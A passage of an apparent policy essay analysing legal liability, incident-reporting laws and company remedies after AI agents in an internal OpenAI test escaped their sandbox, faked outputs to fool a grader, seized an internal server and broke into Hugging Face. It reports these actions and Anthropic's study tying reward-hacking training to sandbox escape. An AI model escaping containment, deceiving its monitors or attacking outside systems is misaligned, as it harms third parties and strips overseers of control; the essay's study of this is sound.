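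The directive also deals with the problem of proof that worries Weil. A court can order a company to disclose evidence and presume the product was defective if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect when technical complexity makes one excessively difficult to prove, as long as the victim shows that a defect is likely.

Hugging Face still couldn't claim under the directive if the intrusion had happened in 2027, because only individuals can. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property that isn't used solely for work, and loss of data that isn't used for work at all. A manufacturer is also not liable for a product it never placed on the market or put into service, which would probably exclude an internal research model. A company can also escape liability by showing that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, unless a member state has removed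 this defence.

### Proposals to protect developers

Some legislators want to reduce developers' liability. SB 813, a California bill of 2025, would have let developers submit their models for certification by a private organisation chosen by the state's attorney general. Courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model was not liable for harm the model caused, but a victim could have overcome that presumption with evidence. In Congress, Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed in 2025 to protect developers from some lawsuits over tools that doctors, lawyers and other professionals use, if the developers published enough about how their systems work.

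Under such proposals, developers would have to accept inspection or disclose more in return for protection. A company that knows which standard it must meet may also be more willing to spend money to meet it. But if an inspector misses a fault, the victim bears the loss. SB 813 would also have increased the victim's burden of proof when the company holds most of the evidence. In its analysis of AB 316, the California Senate Judiciary Committee argued that immunity generally weakens the incentive to be careful and leaves injured people with losses for which they aren't responsible.

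The idea would have made little difference in July unless the certificate covered internal testing.

### The lawsuits of 2026

McCabe reported in *Who should be held responsible when AI goes rogue?* that by autumn an unlikely coalition had formed around the idea that AI companies should be legally responsible when their systems go rogue. In four of the lawsuits, the plaintiffs ask courts to change how companies develop AI.

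| Plaintiff | Defendant | Filed | What the plaintiff wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of Florida | OpenAI and Sam Altman | 1 June | Since autumn, a ban on developing new models without safeguards that a third party has approved |
| LASST | OpenAI | 29 September | A ban on agents accessing other people's systems without permission, and safer development |
| Several nonprofits | Five AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic | 12 November | A freeze on developing advanced AI that can escape human control |
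| State of California | OpenAI | 16 November | Changes to OpenAI's practices, civil penalties and the surrender of profits |

None of these plaintiffs is a company that OpenAI's agents broke into in July. After Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face and Hugging Face indicated that it would not sue, LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, thought it important that "somebody do it," according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026). Tort law normally leaves the decision to sue to the victim, who may have good commercial reasons to stay friendly with the company that harmed it.

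LASST therefore has to explain how the intrusion harmed LASST itself. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face* reports LASST's claim that it had to divert resources from its normal work to educate regulators and the public. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 2023, when it let a doctors' association sue the insurer Aetna under the same unfair competition law because the association had spent staff time responding to Aetna's policy. OpenAI calls LASST's suit "completely without merit".

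California doesn't have this difficulty, because the state can sue on the public's behalf. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* comes closest to what critics of the word "rogue" have been asking for. It dismisses "science fiction fantasies of “rogue” AI systems run amok" and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", alleging that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. If the state can prove that the attack was foreseeable, it will have answered the main defence that AB 316 leaves open.

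The state accuses OpenAI of unfair competition, partly for misleading people about its safeguards, and of creating a public nuisance, a harm to the community at large. It doesn't have to prove that anyone at OpenAI meant to hack Hugging Face. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the nuisance claim is that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. OpenAI can reply that measuring what its models can do helps others defend themselves, but it might have been able to make the same measurements in a safer environment.

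In the complaint, the Attorney General also makes the new allegation that OpenAI admitted to his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK points out that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If a court counted 80 violations by each, the total would be only $400,000, but other ways of counting could produce a much larger sum. A court order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the penalties.

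OpenAI's reply relies on the word "misaligned". In *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, a spokesman told CBS News that the company had made an extensive effort to address "misaligned model activity". He complained that the suit seemed to "single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI company had found. He presented the problem as one the whole industry shares, while the state attributes it to OpenAI's decisions. He didn't say that the agents alone were responsible.

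Showing that other companies have the same problem gives an AI company only a limited defence. In a 1932 case, two tugboats lost the barges they were towing in a storm that working radios would have warned the crews about. Few tugs carried such radios at the time, but a federal appeals court still held the tugs liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. Similarly, if every AI company tests its models in insecure sandboxes, they may all be careless.

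Florida originally accused OpenAI of marketing ChatGPT as safe while it gave dangerous advice (Levine, 2026, *Florida Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT*). The state's claims include negligence and product liability. Product liability is easier to apply to a chatbot that OpenAI supplies to the public than to a model in an internal test. Florida later cited the Hugging Face intrusion and other hacks when it asked for a temporary injunction. National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks* reports that the state also wants the court to stop OpenAI from giving ChatGPT "false human attributes", so a court may have to rule on ChatGPT's human-like presentation as well as its safety.

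The nonprofits' suit against five companies takes the accusation of recklessness to court. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development*, Atkins (2026) reports the nonprofits' argument that the companies have no realistic way to stop the catastrophes their own executives predict. But a judge may hesitate to freeze an industry over a future harm when the legislature could do so and hasn't.

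By the start of December, no court seems to have decided whether any company is liable for its AI agents' hacking in 2026. OpenAI is also defending older kinds of claims. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that at least eight states had already sued over harm from its chatbot. Families of victims and survivors of a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University are also suing. In *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*, Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported on 25 November that OpenAI had asked a federal court to dismiss a number of these suits, arguing that established law doesn't recognise such claims. A company that wins on that ground doesn't need to argue that its AI acted on its own.

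## How laws and safety rules write about AI autonomy

Courts usually deal with a harm after it has happened. Other laws tell AI companies what to do in advance, or how soon to report that something has gone wrong, and many of them describe AI systems acting on their own. This wording can work for a company or against it, as two invented rules show:

- If an AI system breaks into a computer without human approval, the company running it must tell the government within three days.
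- A company is not responsible for a break-in that its AI system carries out without human approval.

In both rules the AI acts alone. Under the first, this gives the company something to do, and under the second it excuses the company. Two questions tell such rules apart:

1. Who has the duty?
2. Does the AI's autonomy give a person or company a duty, or release them from one?

The first question helps identify rules that sound strict but bind nobody, such as "AI systems must not enter computers without permission", unless another clause holds somebody liable when they do. The answer to the second question may also be that autonomy makes no difference, because the company has the same duty either way.

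### Autonomous weapons

In 2019 the countries that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers, adopted eleven guiding principles on autonomous weapons. One is that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, since "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". Another is that policymakers should not anthropomorphise the technology.

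Governments can decide who has to explain an attack by an autonomous weapon, whether or not anyone deserves blame for it. If Sparrow is right that nobody could fairly be blamed for what such a weapon did, adopting a principle wouldn't change that.

The principles are not binding, and they don't specify which person is accountable. They call for a responsible chain of human command, which armies already have. A company that tests AI may not have such a clear chain of command.

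### The European rules

The European Union's AI Act defines an AI system partly by its ability to operate with "varying levels of autonomy". The phrase helps distinguish AI from ordinary software that only follows rules people wrote. A system's autonomy therefore helps bring it under the Act, which places duties on the companies that provide or use it.

Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have further duties, and a voluntary Code of Practice from 2025 sets out how they can meet them. Providers that sign the Code must assess and reduce several risks, including loss of control, which means people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The Code lists misalignment as one possible source of this risk, so signatories share responsibility for addressing it.

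Providers must also report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, an analysis from a legal research institute, explains that signatories of the Code must report a serious cybersecurity breach if their model's involvement "directly or indirectly" led to it. This applies whether the model chose to hack or a criminal told it to. The rule is sensible because nobody has to settle what the model was trying to do before reporting the breach.

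It is less clear that the Act itself requires such a report. Lawmakers defined "serious incident" before they added the rules on general-purpose models. The definition covers harms such as deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and serious damage to property. "Property" seems to mean physical objects, so on a strict reading the break-in at Hugging Face would not count. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, with "(self-)exfiltration" of a model's parameters as an example. LawAI reasonably infers from the prefix "self" that the model can be the attacker as well as the target, but a prefix in brackets is a weak basis for a legal duty.

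OpenAI reported the July intrusion to the AI Office, but not an incident in May, when its agents flooded a registry of software for the Ruby programming language with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. LawAI thinks uncertainty about what companies must report may be part of the reason.

The Act also has a gap for internal models, because it mainly covers models that companies have placed on the European market. OpenAI's unreleased research model may therefore have been outside it. LawAI argues that the intrusion still came under the Act because GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July, also took part. If the research model had acted alone, OpenAI might not have had to report anything. A company's decision to keep a model internal could thus exempt it from reporting, however autonomous the model is.

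### California and New York

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of "frontier models", those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

Its definition of "catastrophic risk" includes both the company and the machine. The first part is about the developer, whose "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model might contribute to a disaster. The disaster has to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The second part lists what the model might do in that incident:

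- give expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The largest developers must plan for such risks, so a model's autonomy creates a duty for the company. The comparison with a human criminal is also useful because theft normally requires intent, and this wording covers an AI that takes something even if no one has decided what it intended.

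But if autonomy is a condition, a company can argue that the condition wasn't met. Suppose staff see an alert and decide to let a test continue, and the model then attacks another firm. The company could claim that the model wasn't autonomous because people were overseeing it. That would be an awkward argument, because the company would be admitting that its own staff had let the test continue.

The definition also covers only a "foreseeable" risk. A company whose model did $2 billion of damage without hurting anyone might argue that nobody could have foreseen it, and that the damage therefore did not result from a catastrophic risk under the law's definition. AB 316 leaves room for a similar argument when a victim sues.

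New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now uses almost the same definitions as SB 53. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. The 72 hours can start as soon as a developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has happened, so the developer can't gain time by delaying a formal conclusion.

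The amendment shortened the list of reportable incidents. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* describes the earlier version, in which a "safety incident" could include a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", if this suggested a risk of critical harm. A critical failure of the developer's technical or organisational controls could also count. July's events would probably have met both descriptions. The amended Act contains neither, so removing a phrase about autonomous AI made the law easier on developers.

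The amended Act also says that it doesn't stop a large developer from asserting that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for a harm. A developer could try to present its model's autonomy as such a factor. But the clause only preserves arguments that a developer may already have under other laws. It wouldn't help a developer that had failed to report an incident, because the penalty is for failing to report, regardless of who caused the harm.

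### The AI Kill Switch Act

Klonick records that Ted Lieu, one of the two sponsors of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), introduced it by warning that "Powerful AI systems can go rogue". But the bill places duties on a "covered entity", a company with at least $500 million a year in revenue from expensive AI models that it makes available to others. The company would have to be able to shut its models down and would have to report certain incidents within 15 days.

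One of those incidents is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which an AI system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. This is close to the usual definition of misalignment, and it would count even if nobody was harmed. Misalignment, a term that critics distrust, would in effect give the government a reason to question a company.

Oddly, the definition might exclude the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents but include the flattering ChatGPT update of 2025. Incidents count as a loss of control only if they happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". (Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) OpenAI could say that the break-in happened during a structured test. The government could reply that the bill describes red-teaming as done in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. But the bill doesn't define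 "other structured testing", so OpenAI might win. The ChatGPT update might have counted because the public was using it and it sought approval in a way OpenAI had not intended.

The draft on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed what its agents had done, so the exception probably wasn't a favour to OpenAI. It may have been meant to let companies look for dangerous behaviour without having to report it every time they find it, which would be a good reason for an exception. Limiting the exception to behaviour that stays inside the test environment could fix the problem.

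The bill also has little on companies with bad intentions. An AI that did exactly what a reckless developer wanted would be neither misaligned nor in a loss-of-control scenario, because it would be following its developer's intentions.

### The texts compared

The U.S. House of Representatives records the bill as introduced on 23 July, and it doesn't seem to have become law. With that, the two questions have these answers:

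| Text | Status in early December 2026 | Who has the duty? | What does the AI's autonomy do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles on autonomous weapons (2019) | Agreed, not binding | People, under the authority of states | Releases nobody |
| EU AI Act | In force, though some duties start later | Companies and others that provide or use AI | Helps to bring a system under the Act |
| EU Code of Practice (2025) | Voluntary; OpenAI has signed | Providers that sign | Loss of control is a risk to assess and reduce; for reporting breaches, autonomy makes no difference |
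| SB 53 | In force, with changes proposed | Developers | Adds to what large developers must plan for, and sometimes to what developers must report |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Signed; takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Developers | Much as in SB 53, but a developer may still blame another "factor" |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Proposed | Large AI companies | Triggers reports and possible shutdown orders, except in tests |

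None of these texts excuses a company just because its AI acted alone. The RAISE Act comes closest, but the developer would still need another law to excuse it.

### An internal test under SB 53

SB 53 is the only American law in the table that was in force in July. If a developer's agents did what OpenAI's did, the developer's lawyers would have to work out what to report.

The first question would be whether the agents ran on a frontier model. LawAI points out that public data don't show whether OpenAI's research model was above the threshold of 10^26 operations. If it was below, OpenAI would have no duty to report what the model did.

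The lawyers would then look for a "critical safety incident", which the law defines as any of four events: someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and this leads to death or injury; a catastrophic risk results in harm; a loss of control causes death or injury; or a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

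| Event | Would the developer have to report it? |
|---|---|
| Agents reach the internet by a forbidden route in May | No, since nobody was hurt |
| Staff let a run continue after an alert on 27 June | No, since a decision by staff is not on the list |
| Agents take over a server inside the company by early July | Probably not, unless they deceived the developer to do it |
| The company resumes testing on 7 July | No, for the same reason as on 27 June |
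| Agents fake outputs to fool the grader | Possibly |
| Agents break into Hugging Face | Probably not, since nobody was hurt and the damage was apparently far below $1 billion |

The faked outputs are the developer's most likely reason to report. The law exempts tests designed to produce deception, but that might not cover ExploitGym, which tests hacking. The lawyers would still have to decide whether an automated grader is one of the developer's "controls", and whether fooling it showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. LawAI doubts that a developer can judge the second question with any confidence, so a company that would rather not report could honestly answer no.

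If the incident qualified, the developer would have 15 days from discovering it to report it, so an incident discovered on 20 July would have to be reported by 4 August. If anyone was in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer would have 24 hours to warn the authorities. The report has to include the date, the reason the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use of a model, and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. A sentence such as "During an internal test, our agents faked results and broke into another company's servers" might be enough. The developer could leave out the alert of 27 June and the decision of 7 July.

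SB 53 can still apply to those decisions in other ways. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The framework must cover internal use, including the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms". If a developer had promised in its framework not to resume a test until staff understood how agents had broken out of it, resuming early would break the law, whatever the agents did next. However, developers write their own frameworks and can leave out such a promise.

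About every three months, large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from internal use. LawAI notes that a developer can limit what the state learns by assessing those risks less thoroughly.

Employees may be a better source. SB 53 forbids a developer to punish certain employees for telling the authorities that the developer's "activities" pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law. This protection covers reports about the company's conduct rather than the model's. If the danger seemed great enough, an employee could report the decision to resume a test even if nothing had gone wrong yet. We don't know whether the three researchers OpenAI dismissed had this protection, because that depends on their jobs and on what they reported.

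### What a definition can leave out

The case for naming autonomous conduct is strong, because laws written for human intruders or malicious users can fail to cover an attack like the one in July. If legislators want such events reported, they have to describe an AI doing something that nobody told it to do. New York's amendment removed that description, which can leave these events unreported.

Politicians' public statements are a poor guide to the laws they propose. In November, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) described AI models that "escaped testing environments", without mentioning a company in that sentence. But its recommendations would bind companies and require independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment.

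Critics have a better case about what happens once an incident meets the definition. Under SB 53, a developer can file a complete report without explaining any of its decisions. The AI Kill Switch Act would require a company that received an emergency order to preserve its model's weights and telemetry (the automatic record of what the model did), but the bill doesn't mention staff messages about whether to stop the test that led to the incident. Officials could subpoena documents and testimony, but some of those messages might be gone by then. The bill makes a company's "degree of culpability" a factor in setting penalties, but this refers to how much the company was to blame for breaking the Act, for instance by failing to report, rather than for running a careless test.

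Klonick adds that most existing and proposed AI rules don't apply to companies' internal use of AI. SB 53 is a partial exception, but it deals more with what a model might do inside the company than with who is allowed to run it there.

Requiring companies to report their own bad decisions wouldn't work, because a company would have to recognise that it had been careless and then accuse itself. The staff who let the run continue on 27 June presumably thought they were right. An agent getting onto the internet is much easier to notice. Employers have to report serious accidents at work for a similar reason. An employer may report only that a worker fell from a scaffold, but an inspector can then ask who put it up and who had complained about it.

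SB 53 describes what the model does, but the bigger problem is how little it requires after an incident. LawAI wants to keep a definition based on events and widen it, so that developers would have to report a model that gets around their controls or carries out a cyberattack on its own, whether or not anyone is harmed. LawAI would also apply the reporting duty to any general-purpose model that a frontier developer builds, require the developer to keep evidence for five years, and let the state compel records and testimony. An official could then start from a report that "an agent left its sandbox" and ask who had seen the earlier alerts.

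California may move in this direction. In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend how to add "a range of loss-of-control incidents" to the reporting rules (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). Their November recommendations would also cut the reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours (CalMatters, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*). Legislators can introduce bills when they return on 7 December, but Newsom is about to leave office, so his successor, Xavier Becerra, will probably decide whether to sign them.

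A shorter deadline would bring in reports sooner but wouldn't make them more informative. For that, the form would need to require the company to state which safeguards it had switched off, what warnings its staff had received, and who decided to continue.

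## Whether the framing favours technical fixes made by the developers

A form that asks who decided to continue a test treats the company's decisions as part of the problem. Critics of words like "misaligned" fear that such words lead people towards another kind of remedy, which the company would carry out itself:

1. If people locate the fault in the model, they will want a better model.
2. Only the developer can make one, because it has the model's weights, the training data and the computers.
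3. So the developer gets the money for the repair, the authority to decide when the repair is good enough, and more time before anyone else steps in.

The first two steps are open to doubt. People who think a model is dangerous may want to confine or ban it, and outsiders can invent training methods for a developer to use. The claim can be partly tested against what people proposed and did after July.

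### Safety as a property of the model

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made an early version of this argument in *AI safety is not a model property*, an AI as Normal Technology essay that Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2024) recommended that March. They rejected the assumption that people can tell whether a model is safe by examining it on its own.

One of their examples is phishing, in which a criminal's email lures the reader to a harmful web page. The email may look like any other message about an urgent deadline. The model that writes it is not given the web page, so the only way to stop it from writing phishing emails is to stop it from writing emails. Email scanners and lists of dangerous addresses work better, and neither is part of the model.

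Narayanan and Kapoor think the assumption that safety is a property of the model has lasted because it is convenient. If it were true, a company could check its model, release it, and be liable only if the model failed to meet the company's guarantee. They also point out that a developer has little reason to find out how much damage criminals could do with its model. The developer might discover a danger it can't remove, and would then have to admit that it was releasing the model anyway. They therefore want outsiders to lead this testing.

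The essay is mainly about misuse, and Narayanan and Kapoor think their argument applies less strongly to accidents and reward hacking. In July some agents had the information that a model lacks in the phishing case, since they wrote that Hugging Face was out of bounds before attacking it. A model with better habits would have stopped there. The system around the model mattered too, because OpenAI's models attacked other systems far less often in later tests that used the instructions and software of its commercial product. Cullen O'Keefe's reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, fits this case well. He argues that some precautions belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that choosing between them takes skill.

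### Shutdown powers or audits

Klonick expects talk of too-powerful machines to produce a different remedy. She thinks it leads legislators to kill switches, which wouldn't address what she believes went wrong in July. In her account, OpenAI disabled its own safeguards, set up its containment badly and exposed another company to harm, with no outside oversight, no duty to disclose and no clear liability. She would prefer four less dramatic measures:

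- mandatory incident reports;
- independent audits of how companies contain and test their models;
- liability for harm to third parties;
- security standards for internal tests.

She also warns that a bad choice would be hard to reverse. Her example is the rules that led to cookie notices on websites, which have survived although people know the rules don't achieve much.

Klonick's prediction conflicts with the claim that the language gives authority to developers, because a law that lets officials shut down a model takes authority away from its developer. She also overstates the contrast between remedies. The AI Kill Switch Act, the bill she criticises, would require incident reports as well as a means of shutting models down. And a reliable off switch is useful even if a company hasn't built an unstoppable machine. OpenAI learned on 20 July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, but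 took nine more days to shut down the last related model. It is now building tools that would let its staff quickly halt tests across the company.

### What AI companies publish

If the critics are right, we would expect companies to study models more than how people use them. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, looked for this pattern in 9,439 papers on generative AI produced by five AI companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. They used keywords and an OpenAI model to pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, 795 from universities and 383 from companies. The model then sorted these by title and abstract into eight categories, including alignment, testing, ethics and bias, and risks after deployment.

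They found that company research increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing, and that most of this work dealt with models before deployment. They estimated that only about 15 to 35% of the testing papers dealt substantively with models after deployment. In a separate keyword search, they found that about 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' papers concerned areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion.

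The 4% seems to be a share of all the companies' papers on generative AI, including those unrelated to safety (67 of 1,527, after adjusting for papers with authors from several institutions). It doesn't mean that 96% of the companies' safety research ignores these areas. The way the papers were sorted also favoured this result, because the alignment category was defined as work before deployment. That category included some studies of flattering chatbots, although flattery does its harm after release.

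Strauss and colleagues attribute the pattern to commercial incentives and to a philosophy in which "the model itself is the source of risk". Both explanations are plausible, but counting papers can't test either. A company might also publish its alignment research and keep its work on deployed products private, since detailed records of harm could help people sue it. Paper counts also don't measure how much a company spends.

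More research on deployed products would not have prevented the July intrusion, which happened during an internal test. The more relevant findings are that companies consistently gave little attention to policy and governance, the category closest to the critics' concerns, and published almost nothing on the safety of agents.

The study also partly supports the idea that only developers can do the work. Company papers averaged 78 citations each, compared with 22 for university papers, and outsiders rarely see the records that would let them study deployed systems. Strauss and colleagues propose giving approved academics samples of those records, accredited auditors deeper access under confidentiality agreements, and regulators the power to demand the rest. Part of the developers' advantage therefore comes from their access to records, which a law could extend to outsiders.

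### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed

OpenAI described its remedies in August, and Anthropic described its own the same month in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The table adds the outside evaluators that both companies brought in later.

| Kind of change | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Rewards for stopping safely or asking for help when a task is impossible; training to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents | Removal of training tasks that reward cheating; new tests for such behaviour before release |
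| Security | Stronger isolation of tests; much wider automatic monitoring | Several layers of protection instead of one; monitoring that can stop a test |
| Management | Clearer rules on who must respond to an alert and who can stop or restart a test; staff moved to safety work | Stricter criteria for dismissing warnings about training tasks; temporary halts to some tests and training |
| Outside oversight | A review by METR and Redwood; agreements with four assessors | A METR team with access like an employee's; other outside evaluators |

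OpenAI called its models' actions misaligned, a description that blames the model, but most of its plan is not about changing the model. Only one of the plan's four parts, alignment, is about that. The others are security and containment, monitoring, and incident response. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the computing power needed for monitoring alone at roughly 20% of what the monitored models use when they run.

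The claim about authority has stronger support. OpenAI decided to pause some training, set the conditions for resuming it, and restarted its largest run on 28 August. An internal safety group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board review its remedies. The company is also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, its main safety document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Security specialists quoted in IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) thought OpenAI's August report left open what standards and controls the whole industry should adopt.

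The change that best answers the critics is OpenAI's new rule that staff should pause an activity after one of the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. On 27 June, staff let a run continue after an alert that was not a false alarm. The new rule would have called for a pause if the monitoring system had rated that alert severe enough. Staff can apply the rule without a theory of what the agents wanted, but OpenAI made the rule and can change it.

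Anthropic's explanations of its incidents focused more on the model over time. In July it mainly blamed its test set-up. On 31 August it also named two alignment problems: the models reasoned their way to convenient conclusions, and they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. In September Anthropic conceded that its checks before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". That autumn, as it talked more about misalignment, it also gave outsiders more access. This may be weak evidence about the effect of the word "misalignment", because public pressure on the company was also growing.

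Some of Anthropic's work came before July, so it can't have been a response to the language used that month. In April the company froze changes to its training tasks for about a month. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, mostly before the summer.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September Amodei pledged to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic with access like an employee's, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun work and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that six METR employees can learn almost anything except users' data, legal matters and the design of the models, and that Anthropic can't forbid them to publish but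 can make them redact information in categories fixed in advance.

This is much more than METR and Redwood had during their six days at OpenAI. An evaluator who stays at a company can watch how it handles an alert before anything has gone wrong.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that OpenAI hired them voluntarily. But he thinks the arrangement falls short of the access Altman promised.

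Such arrangements depend heavily on the company's cooperation. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a repost of a CNBC report, notes that nobody has settled who should pay the evaluators or to whom they should report. Evaluators also need employees who will talk to them. Two of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the company fired them for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI says all three broke its rules on sensitive information. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If he is right, evaluators will learn less at OpenAI, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

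Governments can require oversight that developers can't simply decline, such as the annual audits that Illinois's SB 315 provides for. IAPS doubts that SB 315, or the California and New York laws, would force a company to answer questions about an incident like July's. But an annual audit doesn't depend on a reportable incident, so it could in principle catch a bad rule about alerts earlier. Officials can also ask questions without a new law. In August, CyberScoop reported that 15 state attorneys general had written to OpenAI for more details about the intrusion.

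### Ten proposals after the disclosure

People who think the problem lies in the AI have often asked for measures that no developer could carry out alone. In response to the intrusion, Andrea Miotti of ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against extinction risks from AI, again demanded an international ban on developing superintelligence.

CNAS, which called the intrusion a clear case of misalignment, put alignment research first. Some of its proposals would help developers, such as official guidance that they can collaborate on alignment without breaking competition law. But it also asked for mandatory incident reports, government oversight of internal models, and more money for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's main in-house source of expertise on advanced AI. The centre has about $10 million a year, and CNAS cites recommendations of $59 million to $100 million.

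A September letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar shows that the two kinds of description can work together. It discusses the reasoning that led Mythos 5 to publish its malicious package, and treats this as a further reason to press Anthropic on why the earliest incident went undetected for about three months.

The ten proposals below all followed OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July.

| Who proposed it | Description of the problem | Remedy | Who would act |
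|---|---|---|---|
| Lieu and Moran | Powerful AI can "go rogue" | Means of shutting models down; incident reports | Companies, under government orders |
| ControlAI | Superintelligence threatens humanity | An international ban | Governments |
| Clément Delangue of Hugging Face | The first cyberattack by an autonomous agent | Publication of the details; $100 million of computing power for cyber defence | OpenAI |
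| CNAS | Misalignment, which science can't yet prevent | Research, incident reports, oversight of internal models | Government and developers |
| Toner | Companies may be unable to steer what they build | Quarterly tests of internal models; eventually, resident examiners | Outside examiners |
| Klonick | A company cut corners | Reports, audits, liability, security standards | Government, auditors and courts |
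| Weil | Reasonable care can't remove the danger | Strict liability and compulsory insurance | Courts and insurers |
| IAPS | Developers struggle to contain autonomous systems | Reports, independent checks, more safety research | Government and developers |
| OpenAI | Misaligned models ran with reduced safeguards | Better training, containment, monitoring and response | Mostly OpenAI |
| Anthropic | Poor operational security and two alignment problems | Better training and containment; rules for outside testers; an industry-wide way to slow down | Anthropic, its testers, industry and government |

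Delangue's requests come from ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

The developers rely most on work that developers do themselves. Lieu and Moran, ControlAI, CNAS and IAPS all describe the AI itself as dangerous or hard to control, and all four want governments to act. Three of them ask for incident reports, which are also the first item on Klonick's list. In this sample, the remedies differ more by who proposes them than by how the proposer describes the problem. That is partly because a company's account of what it has changed will naturally be about its own work. Elsewhere, both companies have asked for legislation.

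Ten well-known proposals are enough to refute the claim that people who blame the model always leave the remedy to its developer, but not to rule out a tendency to do so. Suppose a quarter of all outsiders who describe the AI as the problem wanted only fixes by developers. Four such outsiders picked at random would include none of that quarter about 32% of the time (0.75⁴). The four outsiders considered here aren't a random sample either, since people who publish policy proposals are more likely than others to want new policies.

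Critics could also reply that outcomes matter more than proposals. By early December the companies had made their changes, while the AI Kill Switch Act was still a bill. The outside evaluators became involved through promises and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that President Trump presented in late September. So developers have kept most of the authority. But Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and doesn't want to slow the industry, which explains this outcome at least as well as the word "misaligned" does. Companies can also change their own rules much faster than Congress can pass a law.

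### Technical work whoever is to blame

Defenders of alignment research reply that somebody has to do the technical work, however people divide the blame. A court can make a company pay for a break-in, but that won't make its next model stay within set limits. Auditors also need tests that work. Anthropic's checks missed serious misalignment, and an outside auditor with the same tests would probably have missed it too.

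Anthropic ran an experiment that supports this reply. It trained a large model on 80 real training tasks that had let models cheat or could have done so. It then put the model in simulations that drew on the summer's incidents, with another AI system simulating the computers it attacked. The model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack both internal systems and those of other companies. The same model without this training did not behave nearly as badly, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models. The study is the company's own and the attacks were simulated, but it is good evidence that rewarding a model for cheating can make it more dangerous in other ways. Removing tasks that allow cheating is therefore a useful technical fix.

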